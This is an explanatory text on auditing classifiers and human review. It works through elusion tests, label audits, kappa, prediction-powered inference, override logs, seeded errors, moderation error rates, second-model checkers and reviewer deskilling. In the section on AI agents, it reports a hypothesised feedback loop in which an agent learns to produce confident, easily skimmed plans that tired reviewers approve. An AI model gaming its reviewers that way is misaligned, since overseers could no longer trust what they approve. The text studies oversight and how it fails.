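American lawyers have had this problem for more than a decade, with far larger collections. In a civil case, each side has to search its files for documents the other side has requested. Technology-assisted review uses a classifier to predict which documents are relevant, and people may never read the rest. Lawyers check the unread documents with an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of them. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

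Low elusion does not imply high recall, though it is easy to mistake one for the other. In the benefits example, elusion is 20 out of 9,330, or 0.2%. If the classifier flagged nothing, elusion would be only 2%, but recall would be zero. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an elusion rate of 5% corresponds to a recall of 55%, because the discarded documents outnumber those kept by nine to one.

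In one worked example, a collection holds 500,000 documents, of which an earlier sample suggested about 10,000 were relevant. The classifier selects 8,500 documents, and lawyers find 10 relevant ones in a sample of 1,500 from the rest. This gives an estimated recall of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. The interval should be even wider, because the calculation treats the estimate of 10,000 relevant documents as exact.

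For a time, many lawyers used samples of 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules* calls an "odd fixation". A sample of that size estimates elusion to within two percentage points. The same margin does not apply to recall, and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately sampling can measure it. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that estimating recall to within five points requires about 385 relevant documents in the sample. If 2% of a collection is relevant, the lawyers would have to read about 19,250 documents to find that many.

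A federal court in Illinois ordered a more thorough test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). A party that used technology-assisted review had to draw 3,000 documents at random from three groups: 500 that the review had found relevant, 500 that a person had read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knew the case then labelled them all without knowing each document's group or any earlier label.

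Suppose the review found 20,000 documents relevant, people rejected 30,000, and the software excluded 450,000. These are the results the lawyer might report:

| Group | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Found relevant | 400 of 500 | 16,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 25 of 500 | 1,500 |
| Excluded by the software | 10 of 2,000 | 2,250 |

Estimated recall is 16,000 out of 19,750, or 81%. An elusion test, which samples only the excluded documents, would have missed the 1,500 relevant documents that people wrongly rejected and put recall at 88%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* makes the same objection to relying on an elusion sample and recommends also sampling the documents people have read. The court applied the test even where people had read everything, so it did not assume that human review was complete.

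The court treated a recall of 70–80% as consistent with an adequate review, but declined to make it a fixed pass mark. It also considered whether the missed documents were important or merely duplicates. That flexibility suits a lawsuit, where the other side can examine the missed documents and object. A benefits agency that audits itself has no opponent to challenge its interpretation, so it needs a fixed limit more than a court does.

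Language models let lawyers do part of the audit earlier. A model that classifies documents from written instructions needs no long training period, so Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing the instructions on a random sample before applying them to the whole collection. Relativity, whose software reviews documents with a language model, reports elusion, precision and recall with 95% confidence intervals for such tests.

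### An audit of 400 labels

An audit of labels for rule-based decisions shows most of the steps in practice. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a data set for training a language model to recognise evidence that could change a decision, such as whether someone is eligible for a service. Each of its 6,913 pairs showed a case before and after a change to its text, usually to one piece of evidence. With a language model's help, the researchers labelled whether the condition that the evidence concerned was satisfied, not satisfied or unknown after the change. They worked out the decision from the rules.

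Three reviewers separately judged each of 400 randomly chosen pairs before discussing their disagreements. They could not see the reference labels for the changed case, the model's judgements or each other's answers. They learned what kind of change the researchers had intended only after making their first judgement about the condition.

| What the reviewers checked | Correct out of 400 | 95% interval |
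|---|---|---|
| The evidence concerned the right condition | 400 | 99.1–100% |
| The change followed its instructions | 389 | 95.1–98.5% |
| Label for the condition | 363 | 87.5–93.2% |
| Resulting decision | 385 | 93.9–97.7% |

The classifier got 37 condition labels wrong, but only 15 decisions were wrong, because a mistake about one condition often leaves the decision unchanged. An applicant who fails the income test will be rejected even if the classifier misreads her residency. An agency that audits only final decisions would miss such errors, though the same mistake would matter for an applicant who passes the income test.

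The sample implies that about 640 of the 6,913 condition labels were wrong before correction, or between 470 and 860 allowing for chance. Correcting the 37 errors in the sample would therefore fix only a small share of the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues assumed the labels for the original cases were correct, so the audit did not cover mistakes in them.

The same researchers had reviewed another 400 pairs while building the data set, but they chose those to cover every group of related cases and the kinds of change most prone to error. This earlier review helped them find mistakes but, as they say, could not give an unbiased error rate. Similarly, an agency that audits its most suspicious claims can't use the results as an unbiased error rate for all claims.

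### When the auditors are wrong

Auditors count a classifier's errors by comparing its labels with their own, which can also be wrong. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. In a newer study they cite, human reviewers found about 55% of the relevant documents and a generative AI system found 96%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which has an interest in that comparison. But human reviewers also have high miss rates outside law, as the English breast-screening data showed.

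Comparing two auditors' answers gives some indication of how reliable they are. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who call nearly every claim honest will agree nearly every time. In 1960, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa (κ), that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned categories at random but used each category as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

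Suppose two auditors label 300 flagged and 300 unflagged claims, and within each group they call the same number of claims fraudulent.

| | Both say fraud | They disagree | Both say honest | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 66 | 36 | 198 | 88.0% | 0.70 |
| Unflagged | 1 | 4 | 295 | 98.7% | 0.33 |

On the unflagged claims, each auditor calls 1% fraudulent, so they would agree 98.02% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of 98.7% is only slightly higher. The low kappa means that the auditors do not agree about which of these claims are fraudulent, which is what the audit is meant to determine. The agency may need to define fraud more clearly, or auditors may need to contact claimants. With so few frauds, one different answer would change kappa a lot, so the agency should also look at the four disputed files.

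A high kappa does not prove that the auditors are right. If the agency trained both to treat cash income as a sign of fraud, they will agree and make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report neither kappa nor how often their reviewers agreed before discussion, so readers cannot tell how difficult the judgements were.

Even a small auditor error rate can badly distort an estimate of something rare. Suppose an auditor recognises 90% of the frauds she reads and wrongly calls 1% of honest claims fraudulent. If she labelled all 9,330 unflagged claims, she would find 18 of the 20 frauds and mislabel 93 honest claims as fraudulent. The agency would conclude that the classifier had missed 111 frauds and that its recall was 62%, when it was 90%.

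If the agency knows the auditor's error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The observed rate is 1.19%, so the true rate is (0.0119 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.21%. But if the agency believes the false-alarm rate is 1% when it is really 0.5%, the formula gives a negative fraud rate. It is more practical to have a second auditor investigate every apparent fraud among the unflagged claims, since a sample of 300 will contain only three or four. Some of the claims the first auditor called honest also need a second reading, or the agency won't discover the frauds she missed.

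Ahmadia and colleagues suggest a way for auditors to catch their own mistakes. After labelling every document blind, auditors see the classifier's labels, reconsider the ones they disagreed with, and log any changes. This will correct some mistakes, but it also biases the result towards the classifier, because auditors who revisit only disagreements can only move closer to its labels. It would be fairer to mix the disputed cases with some on which the auditor and the classifier agreed, and give them all to someone who does not know which label came from the classifier.

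### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Sometimes an agency or a researcher wants to know how common something is across a large collection, and has a language model label everything. A small human-labelled sample can then do more than measure the model's errors, because it can also remove their effect on the final figure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a general method of doing this, which makes no assumptions about how the model works. *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula for an average:

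θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first sum covers N cases that only the model has labelled, where f(X) is its label for case X. The second covers n cases that people have also labelled, where Y is the human label. The estimate is therefore the average machine label plus the average difference between the human and machine labels.

Suppose a language model labels 50,000 letters to a benefits agency and classifies 30% of them as complaints about late payment. People and the model then both label another 500 letters, drawn at random from the same mail. In those 500, the model wrongly counts 40 letters as complaints and misses 15. The complaint rate from the human labels therefore differs from the model's by (15 − 40) / 500, or −5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 25%.

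The 95% confidence interval extends about 2.9 points either side of the estimate. With the 500 human labels alone, it would have extended about 3.8 points, and the agency would have needed around 850 human labels to match the combined method. The combined method is more precise because the model is right on 89% of letters, so the differences between its labels and the human labels vary less than the human labels themselves.

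If the model is poor, the differences can vary more than the human labels, and the formula then makes the interval wider. A later version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), avoids this by multiplying the machine labels by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. *PPI++* chooses λ from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased, and that a suitable choice guarantees a variance no larger than with human labels alone.

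The method does little to help the agency find its 20 missed frauds. The classifier labels every unflagged claim honest, so its labels can't distinguish the fraudulent ones. Its scores might help if frauds are concentrated near the threshold. The method also depends on the human labels being right. If people labelled the letters after seeing the model's answer, they would repeat some of its mistakes, and the correction would be too small.

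Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, extends the same idea to samples in which some cases were more likely to be chosen than others. Each case keeps its machine label unless a person has labelled it, in which case its value becomes

machine label + (human label − machine label) / probability of selection.

Suppose a claim has a one in ten chance of being selected for review. The model classifies it as honest (0), but a reviewer marks it fraudulent (1). Its value becomes 0 + 1/0.1, or 10, because it represents ten similar claims. The researcher can then average these values or use them in a regression, for example to test whether fraud is more common in one region. The result is valid even if the model is poor, because its validity depends on the selection probabilities, which the researcher set.

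In 2025, Joachim Baumann and colleagues used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social-science studies. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about one in three of the hypotheses tested, and labels from small models for about half. Common statistical corrections reduced false findings but made researchers miss more real effects. This is predictable when the corrections rely on a small human sample, because a corrected estimate with a wide confidence interval often cannot detect a modest effect.

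Auditors can reduce the cost of human labelling by choosing carefully which cases to label. In 2025, Kristina Gligorić and colleagues used language models' stated confidence to decide which texts people should label. On tasks about politeness, political stance and bias, they needed over 25% fewer human labels for equally good estimates. The approach resembles active learning, but every text has a known chance of being selected, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

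### Why a log of overrides is not an audit

Agencies' records of overrides contain many human verdicts, but they are a poor substitute for an audit. They cover only the cases the system selected for review, and the reviewers knew the prediction when they judged each case.

The benefits agency's log contains no information about the 9,330 unflagged claims. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs when a court releases some defendants and detains others, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended. The missing cases are not a random subset, so a larger log does not help.

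Even for flagged cases, the log is an unreliable way to estimate the classifier's precision. The three caseworkers from the earlier examples are equally good at telling right flags from wrong ones, but they differ in how readily they override. Each caseworker's decisions would therefore give a different estimate of the precision, which is actually 27%.

| Caseworker | Flags upheld out of 670 | Precision according to the log |
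|---|---|---|
| Dan, who distrusts the classifier | 104 | 16% |
| Anna | 260 | 39% |
| Ben, who tends to accept flags | 422 | 63% |

If Ben reviewed all the flags, the agency would think its classifier was more than twice as precise as it is. Stronger automation bias among reviewers makes the classifier appear better.

Retraining on Ben's verdicts builds these errors into the next classifier. Of the 422 claims Ben upheld as fraudulent, 245 (58%) were honest, and the new classifier will learn to flag claims like them. A developer who also labels every unflagged claim honest will mislabel the 20 missed frauds. Testing the new classifier against Ben's verdicts would not reveal the problem, because a classifier that repeated them exactly would score 100% even though only 42% of its flags were right.

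Caseworkers' overrides can still be useful for retraining and for spotting new types of mistake, such as when caseworkers clear a run of flags after an employer changes its payroll software. But to test whether retraining has helped, the agency needs a separate set of randomly chosen, blindly labelled claims, and developers must not train on that set.

### Testing the reviewers

An audit of the classifier does not show how well caseworkers catch its mistakes. The agency can test this by seeding their normal cases with errors. It takes old claims known to be honest, changes the identifying details, and adds them to the queue with a flag. It must remove them before they affect anyone's payment.

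The agency should also add claims that it knows to be fraudulent. Otherwise a caseworker who cleared every flag would get a perfect score. With both legitimate and fraudulent claims, the agency can separate her sensitivity from her response bias.

Airports have long used a version of this called threat image projection. While a screener examines X-rays of real luggage, software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb. The screener responds as if the item were real, then sees a message that it was a test. This gives the airport a detection rate for each screener, which it couldn't get from real bombs because they are so rare. The inserted images also make targets more common, which should reduce the misses that Wolfe and colleagues found when targets seldom appear.

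Bainbridge worried that artificial failures would teach operators to distrust their equipment. Telling screeners immediately that an image was a test should limit that effect. A greater weakness is that detection rates apply only to threats like those in the image library. If screeners learn to recognise the library's images, or if inserted items look slightly artificial, the rates will overstate how well screeners detect real threats.

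Estimating how often one caseworker catches wrong flags takes a long time. If Ben clears 10 of 20 seeded wrong flags and Anna clears 16 of 20, his true rate could be between about 30% and 70%, and hers between 58% and 92%. With 100 seeded errors each, the agency could clearly tell them apart. A caseworker who reads 60 flags a day, one in fifty of them a seeded error, would need about four months to see 100.

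Reviewers may also catch seeded errors more easily than the classifier's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this for software, where one AI model may write code and another check it. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the first model's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws somebody else planted. A ratio of 1 means the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, and a higher ratio means both tend to fail in the same places. If Ben misses 50% of the classifier's own wrong flags and 25% of the seeded ones, his ratio is 2. The agency can calculate this only with a blind audit of real flags, which shows which ones he should have cleared. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view loses this independence, but presents the article's main claims as hypotheses to test.

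Planting errors lets auditors calculate a detection rate, because they know how many errors they planted. Ghanem describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the United States' defence research agency, in which AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities, or 86%. The systems also found 18 previously unknown real flaws, but nobody can calculate a detection rate for real flaws without knowing how many the systems missed.

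A check that takes less work is to compare each caseworker's override rate with the error rate from a blind audit. If 73% of flags are wrong and Ben overrides only 37%, he must be leaving at least 49% of the wrong flags in place. Dan overrides 84%, so he must be clearing some real frauds. The comparison can expose a problem, but it cannot show that a caseworker is overriding the right flags, since random overrides could match the error rate too.

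Time per case is also easy to record, but it can be misread. If opening a claim's documents takes a minute and a caseworker upholds the flag after eight seconds, she has not checked it. But quick decisions on plain cases can be sensible. In the German screening study, radiologists spent less time on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, and the AI group still found more cancers. Seeded errors help show whether a caseworker is being efficient or careless. If she misses them mainly when she decides quickly, she is going too fast. If she misses as many when she takes her time, the file probably lacks the evidence she needs. If an agency sets a minimum time instead, staff may just leave files open on the screen until it has passed.

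## Review at volume: time, staffing, machine checkers and lost skill

A caseworker who spends five minutes on each of the benefits agency's 670 flags needs about 56 hours to get through them all. At twenty seconds each, she needs less than four hours. The agency could call either one human review, but in twenty seconds she can read little more than the flag itself.

### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

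Suppose 670 flags arrive each week and the caseworkers have 50 hours to review them, enough for 600 flags at five minutes each. The backlog then grows by 70 flags a week. After six months, the backlog is 1,820 claims, and a new flag waits about three weeks for review. If the agency withholds payments until review, claimants, most of them honest, go without money while they wait.

The agency could raise the threshold until the classifier produces only 600 flags a week. The 70 flags this removes would have the lowest scores, so relatively few of them should be frauds. But if seven were, recall would fall from 90% to 86.5%. The agency would then be setting the threshold according to how many staff it has, rather than how much harm each kind of mistake does.

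Checks can also get shorter without anyone deciding to shorten them. Caseworkers have to save only half a minute per file to get through 670 flags in 50 hours. If the number of flags then doubles, they have a little over two minutes for each. Suppose checks shrink to twenty seconds, and Anna's d' (her ability to tell wrong flags from right ones) falls from 2.1 to 1 while her criterion stays the same. She would leave 191 wrong flags in place instead of 98, and clear 42 real frauds instead of 18. At the earlier prices, the extra mistakes would cost about 4,300, while the shorter checks would save about 1,250.

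Queues also form when the agency has enough staff on average, because flags don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reading times that vary widely, the average wait is

reading time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of her time that the reviewer is busy. With five-minute files, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time keeps a new flag waiting for 20 minutes on average. At 95% the wait is 95 minutes, and at 99% it is more than eight hours. An agency that wants prompt review therefore has to pay for some spare time.

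### How large platforms divide the work

Content moderation can involve too many items for people to review them all. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of all uploads, which implies roughly 35 billion uploads. Checking each one for twenty seconds would have taken about 400,000 full-time reviewers.

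Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes a typical division of labour. Software limits how fast an account can post, which hinders bots. Other software compares new posts with material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes exact or near copies. AI classifiers assess posts that don't match any of this material, and can leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or select it for human review. Reviewers receive the selected posts along with users' reports, and software puts the most severe, fastest-spreading and most probable violations first. This fits the cost rule for routing claims, because a mistake about a post does more harm when more people will see it.

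The share of removals that Meta automated in the European Union in the first half of 2025 varied greatly with the kind of violation.

| Reason for removal from Facebook | Removals | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
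| All removals, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 81% |

Without spam, the automated share falls from 81% to 66%. People still make most of the removals for bullying and incitement, where the same words can be a joke between friends or a threat. People also handled all of the roughly 654,000 notices in which users reported illegal content, except duplicates, which received the original decision. About 19% of those notices led Meta to remove or restrict something.

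TikTok relies more on automation. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If those moderators had to confirm every removal, each would have to check about 220 in a seven-hour day. That allows just under two minutes per removal and leaves no time for appeals, users' reports or doubtful posts.

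The European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, does not set how much they must spend on moderation, according to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*. It allows automated moderation, but platforms should have qualified staff to keep their handling of complaints fair.

### What the published error rates measure

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template for their reports under the Act. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first figures, which cover automated moderation in the second half of 2025. The platforms calculated these figures themselves.

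| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its recall is only 52%, because violations are rare. YouTube's recall is close to zero for users' content and close to 100% for advertisements. This gap is so large that the two figures probably do not measure the same thing.

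TikTok's reported recall is far higher than Facebook's, but it may not be recall in the usual sense. Social Media Today reports that in the same half-year TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review (the recall in the table), and that TikTok confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions as correct (the precision). If TikTok calculated recall only from violations that somebody found, the figure leaves out the videos that everybody missed.

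Definitions have also changed. For September 2023, TikTok counted an error when it reinstated a video or advertisement after an appeal, and reported an error rate of about 6%. For the last quarter of that year, it counted decisions that it overturned, and reported 1.4%. TikTok (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and the figure became 91.8% under the common template half a year later. These figures don't show whether the moderation got better or worse.

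Meta's figures also depend on what it counts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put worldwide precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to about one removal in ten was wrong. The figures of 96% and 97% are for automated moderation in Europe, so both sets may be correct. But for 23.8 million removals, 90% precision would mean about 2.4 million mistakes, and 96% would mean fewer than a million.

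The share of appeals that succeed can differ greatly from the share of decisions that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 40% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 85,000 appeals. Even if it settles every appeal correctly, it will reverse 47% of the appealed removals and 4% of all removals, while the true error rate is 10%.

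The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Pingen reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

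Appeals in content moderation can also reveal missed violations, which complaints to a benefits agency rarely do. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about posts that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Euronews (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026, the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. The centre only reviewed decisions that somebody chose to dispute, so platforms do not necessarily misjudge 70% of all reported hate speech.

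An independent reviewer also needs the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe says that in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms cannot or will not provide the content it needs to reach its own view.

The share of decisions that platforms automate is uncertain. Platforms must publish summary reports and record individual decisions in a public database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but recorded no decision in the database as fully automated. X recorded nearly all its decisions as made without automation and on the same day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

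### Using a second model to check the first

A platform or agency can save human time by having a second model label the same cases and sending people only the cases where the models disagree. Unlike escalating cases by confidence, this can catch mistakes that the first model makes confidently, but it works only if the second model makes different mistakes.

Suppose two models each label 100,000 posts and each gets 95% right. The table shows what happens as their mistakes overlap more.

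| Share of the first model's mistakes that the second repeats | Agreement between the models | Posts people review | Wrong labels nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (unrelated mistakes) | 90.5% | 9,500 | 250 |
| 50% | 95% | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 80% | 98% | 2,000 | 4,000 |

As the overlap grows, the models agree more often, so people have less to review and more wrong labels go through. A manager who watched only the number of disputes would think the system was improving.

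Language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the second model from another supplier is still sensible, but it does not make the two models' errors independent.

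How well language models agree with people depends on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco et al., 2025) compared 11 models with human judgements in 20 datasets. Some models were reliable on some tasks, but agreement varied with the quality being judged, the expertise of the human judges, and whether a person or a machine had written the text. The models are old and their scores are out of date, but the variation is a good reason to test a machine checker on the agency's own cases. Even a checker that usually agrees with people is inadequate if it disagrees with them on most of the cases the first model got wrong.

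A reviewer and a second model may also make the same mistake because both rely on the same incorrect reference material (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). If the benefits agency gave two models and a caseworker the same outdated income limit, all three could agree on the wrong answer.

To find such mistakes, people have to check a random sample of the cases where the models agree. In the example above, a sample of 300 would contain about one wrong label if the models' mistakes were unrelated, and about eight if the second model repeated half of the first model's mistakes.

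### Whether reviewers lose the skill to check

Automation can leave people with fewer chances to practise the work they are supposed to check. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators in 1983, and the best-known recent evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

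*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

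The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but lost skill is only one possible explanation. Gan and Gan note that an observational study like this cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, in the mix of patients or in other conditions. The centres also recorded 74% more examinations in the second period than in the first, a total of 1,382, including 734 with AI. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which was also below the earlier rate without it. That would be surprising if the patients were alike and only unaided skill had declined. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma, though they might have grown used to waiting for a prompt.

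Gan and Gan cite a related study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual approach more strongly than total flight experience did. This study is also observational, but it suggests that long experience doesn't fully make up for a lack of recent practice.

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of how much unaided skill an organization keeps when it has an automated checker. They measure evidence by the square of d', because independent sources then add up:

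d'² = what an untrained person can detect + trained human skill + what the checker adds.

People lose some skill in each period, and the organization decides how much practice and training to pay for. A better machine checker makes extra human skill less useful while the checker is working, so the organization maintains less of that skill. The table gives simulated results for three organizations that each allow 5% false alarms. "Practice kept" is the share of routine work that people still do for practice.

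| Checker | Practice kept | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The strongest checker is still the best choice for reducing total mistakes. Over a long period that includes interruptions, an organization with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, while one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During interruptions alone, however, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. An organization that cannot accept that many misses during an interruption has to set a minimum level of skill, because minimizing average costs will not produce one. In the simulation, requiring people to find at least half of the errors without the strongest checker raises costs by about 15%.

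If a share q of skill survives each period, practice and training must add (1 − q)K per period to keep skill at a required level K. An organization also needs a reserve of skill if new training takes time to work. If training first helps L periods after a failure begins, and nothing else restores skill in the meantime, the organization must start with at least K / q^(L−1).

Suppose the benefits agency wants caseworkers to match Anna without an automated checker, catching 80% of wrong flags and clearing 10% of right ones. That requires a d'² of 4.51. If an untrained person would have 0.25, trained skill must account for the other 4.26. If 10% of that skill fades each period, practice must add 0.43 per period to maintain it. If new training takes four periods to help, the caseworkers must begin with trained skill of 4.26 / 0.9³, or 5.84. They would then catch 88% of wrong flags when the failure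 began and still catch 80% three periods later.

The 10% loss is an illustration, so the agency would have to measure its own caseworkers' loss by testing them repeatedly on new cases without the tool. These tests need many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases estimates d' only to within about 0.5 either way, which is too imprecise to detect one period's loss.

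Some regulators require practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay active. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The agency could require each caseworker to judge a minimum number of claims without seeing a prediction. The blind audit sample already consists of such claims, so rotating caseworkers through the audit would give them practice with little extra work. The agency should also record which caseworkers do this. Three years after the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

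### When the system does the analysis itself

Agencies now also use general-purpose language models to summarise files, assess risks and recommend decisions. Researchers disagree about whether a person can usefully review this work.

In the preprint *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) draw on policing to argue against human review. They accept that it can work for a narrow classifier, which outputs a score or category and whose developers have measured its accuracy on a defined task. The reviewer considers whether the result makes sense given what else she knows and takes responsibility for the decision, without having to repeat the calculation.

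A general-purpose model that analyses a case does work the reviewer would otherwise do. Suppose it condenses a 40-page claim file into one page and leaves out a letter explaining a gap in the claimant's income. Every sentence in the summary may be true, so the caseworker can discover the omission only by reading the file, which takes the time the summary was meant to save. Relins and Birks call human review "conceptually incoherent" for many of these tasks because agencies expect both the time saved by automation and the safety of a human judgement that uses up that time. The model's explanation does not solve the problem, since it may be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

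Relins and Birks's argument is strongest for summaries and open-ended assessments, where the output doesn't show what was left out. It is weaker when a language model only assigns categories, which they would still treat as general-purpose AI, however narrow the task. An agency can measure such a model's errors on a blind, random sample, as it would for any other classifier, provided it repeats the test when the supplier changes the model. Checking can also be much quicker than doing the work, as it was for people who followed a highlighted route through a large maze.

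Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are more hopeful in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which concerns AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction. They agree that present arrangements fail, and argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which an agent trained on tired people's approvals learns to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

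They propose designing the software and the job around the person. An agent could stop before a consequential action and offer alternatives, or complete a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Software could check anything that needs no judgement, such as whether a total is correct. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks, stop rewarding fast approvals, and ensure that reviewers do not benefit from the output they approve. The best argument for this approach is that several measures, including breaks, rotation, audits and seeded errors, do not depend on the reviewer being alert. Mitchell and her co-authors also accept that better tools alone will not be enough.

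Mitchell and her co-authors draw most of their proposals from other research and do not test the whole package. The evidence for one proposal, cognitive forcing, is mixed. They also warn that measuring reviewers' speed and override rates is a form of workplace surveillance, and that the measures may stop being useful once they become targets.

There is some evidence that people can supervise agents in ways other than reading the finished work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who anticipated an agent's mistakes and configured it to avoid them, then revised its plan before it started. But Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also points out that effective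 oversight may be expensive enough to remove much of the benefit of letting an agent work by itself.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a task can be broken into parts that are quicker to check than to do. A caseworker can quickly compare a sum with two payslips, or a quotation with the letter it came from. She has no comparable shortcut for deciding whether a summary is complete. If a full file takes 20 minutes to read and a summary takes two, reviewing 670 summaries takes about 22 hours instead of 223. The agency could spend another 22 hours reading a random tenth of the files in full to estimate how often summaries omit something important. This would not protect the other 603 claimants from omissions in their own summaries.

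## Human review as a legal safeguard, and how it has worked

When a benefits agency stops a claimant's payment because a classifier flagged her case, she needs someone to check her file and restore the money if the flag was wrong. European law and the laws of several American states require human review of some automated decisions, but they differ in which decisions they cover and what the reviewer must do. Official reviews, lawsuits and research on four government classifiers show how well this safeguard has protected people.

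### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Stopping a benefit would almost certainly qualify. An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if an EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice said in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights.

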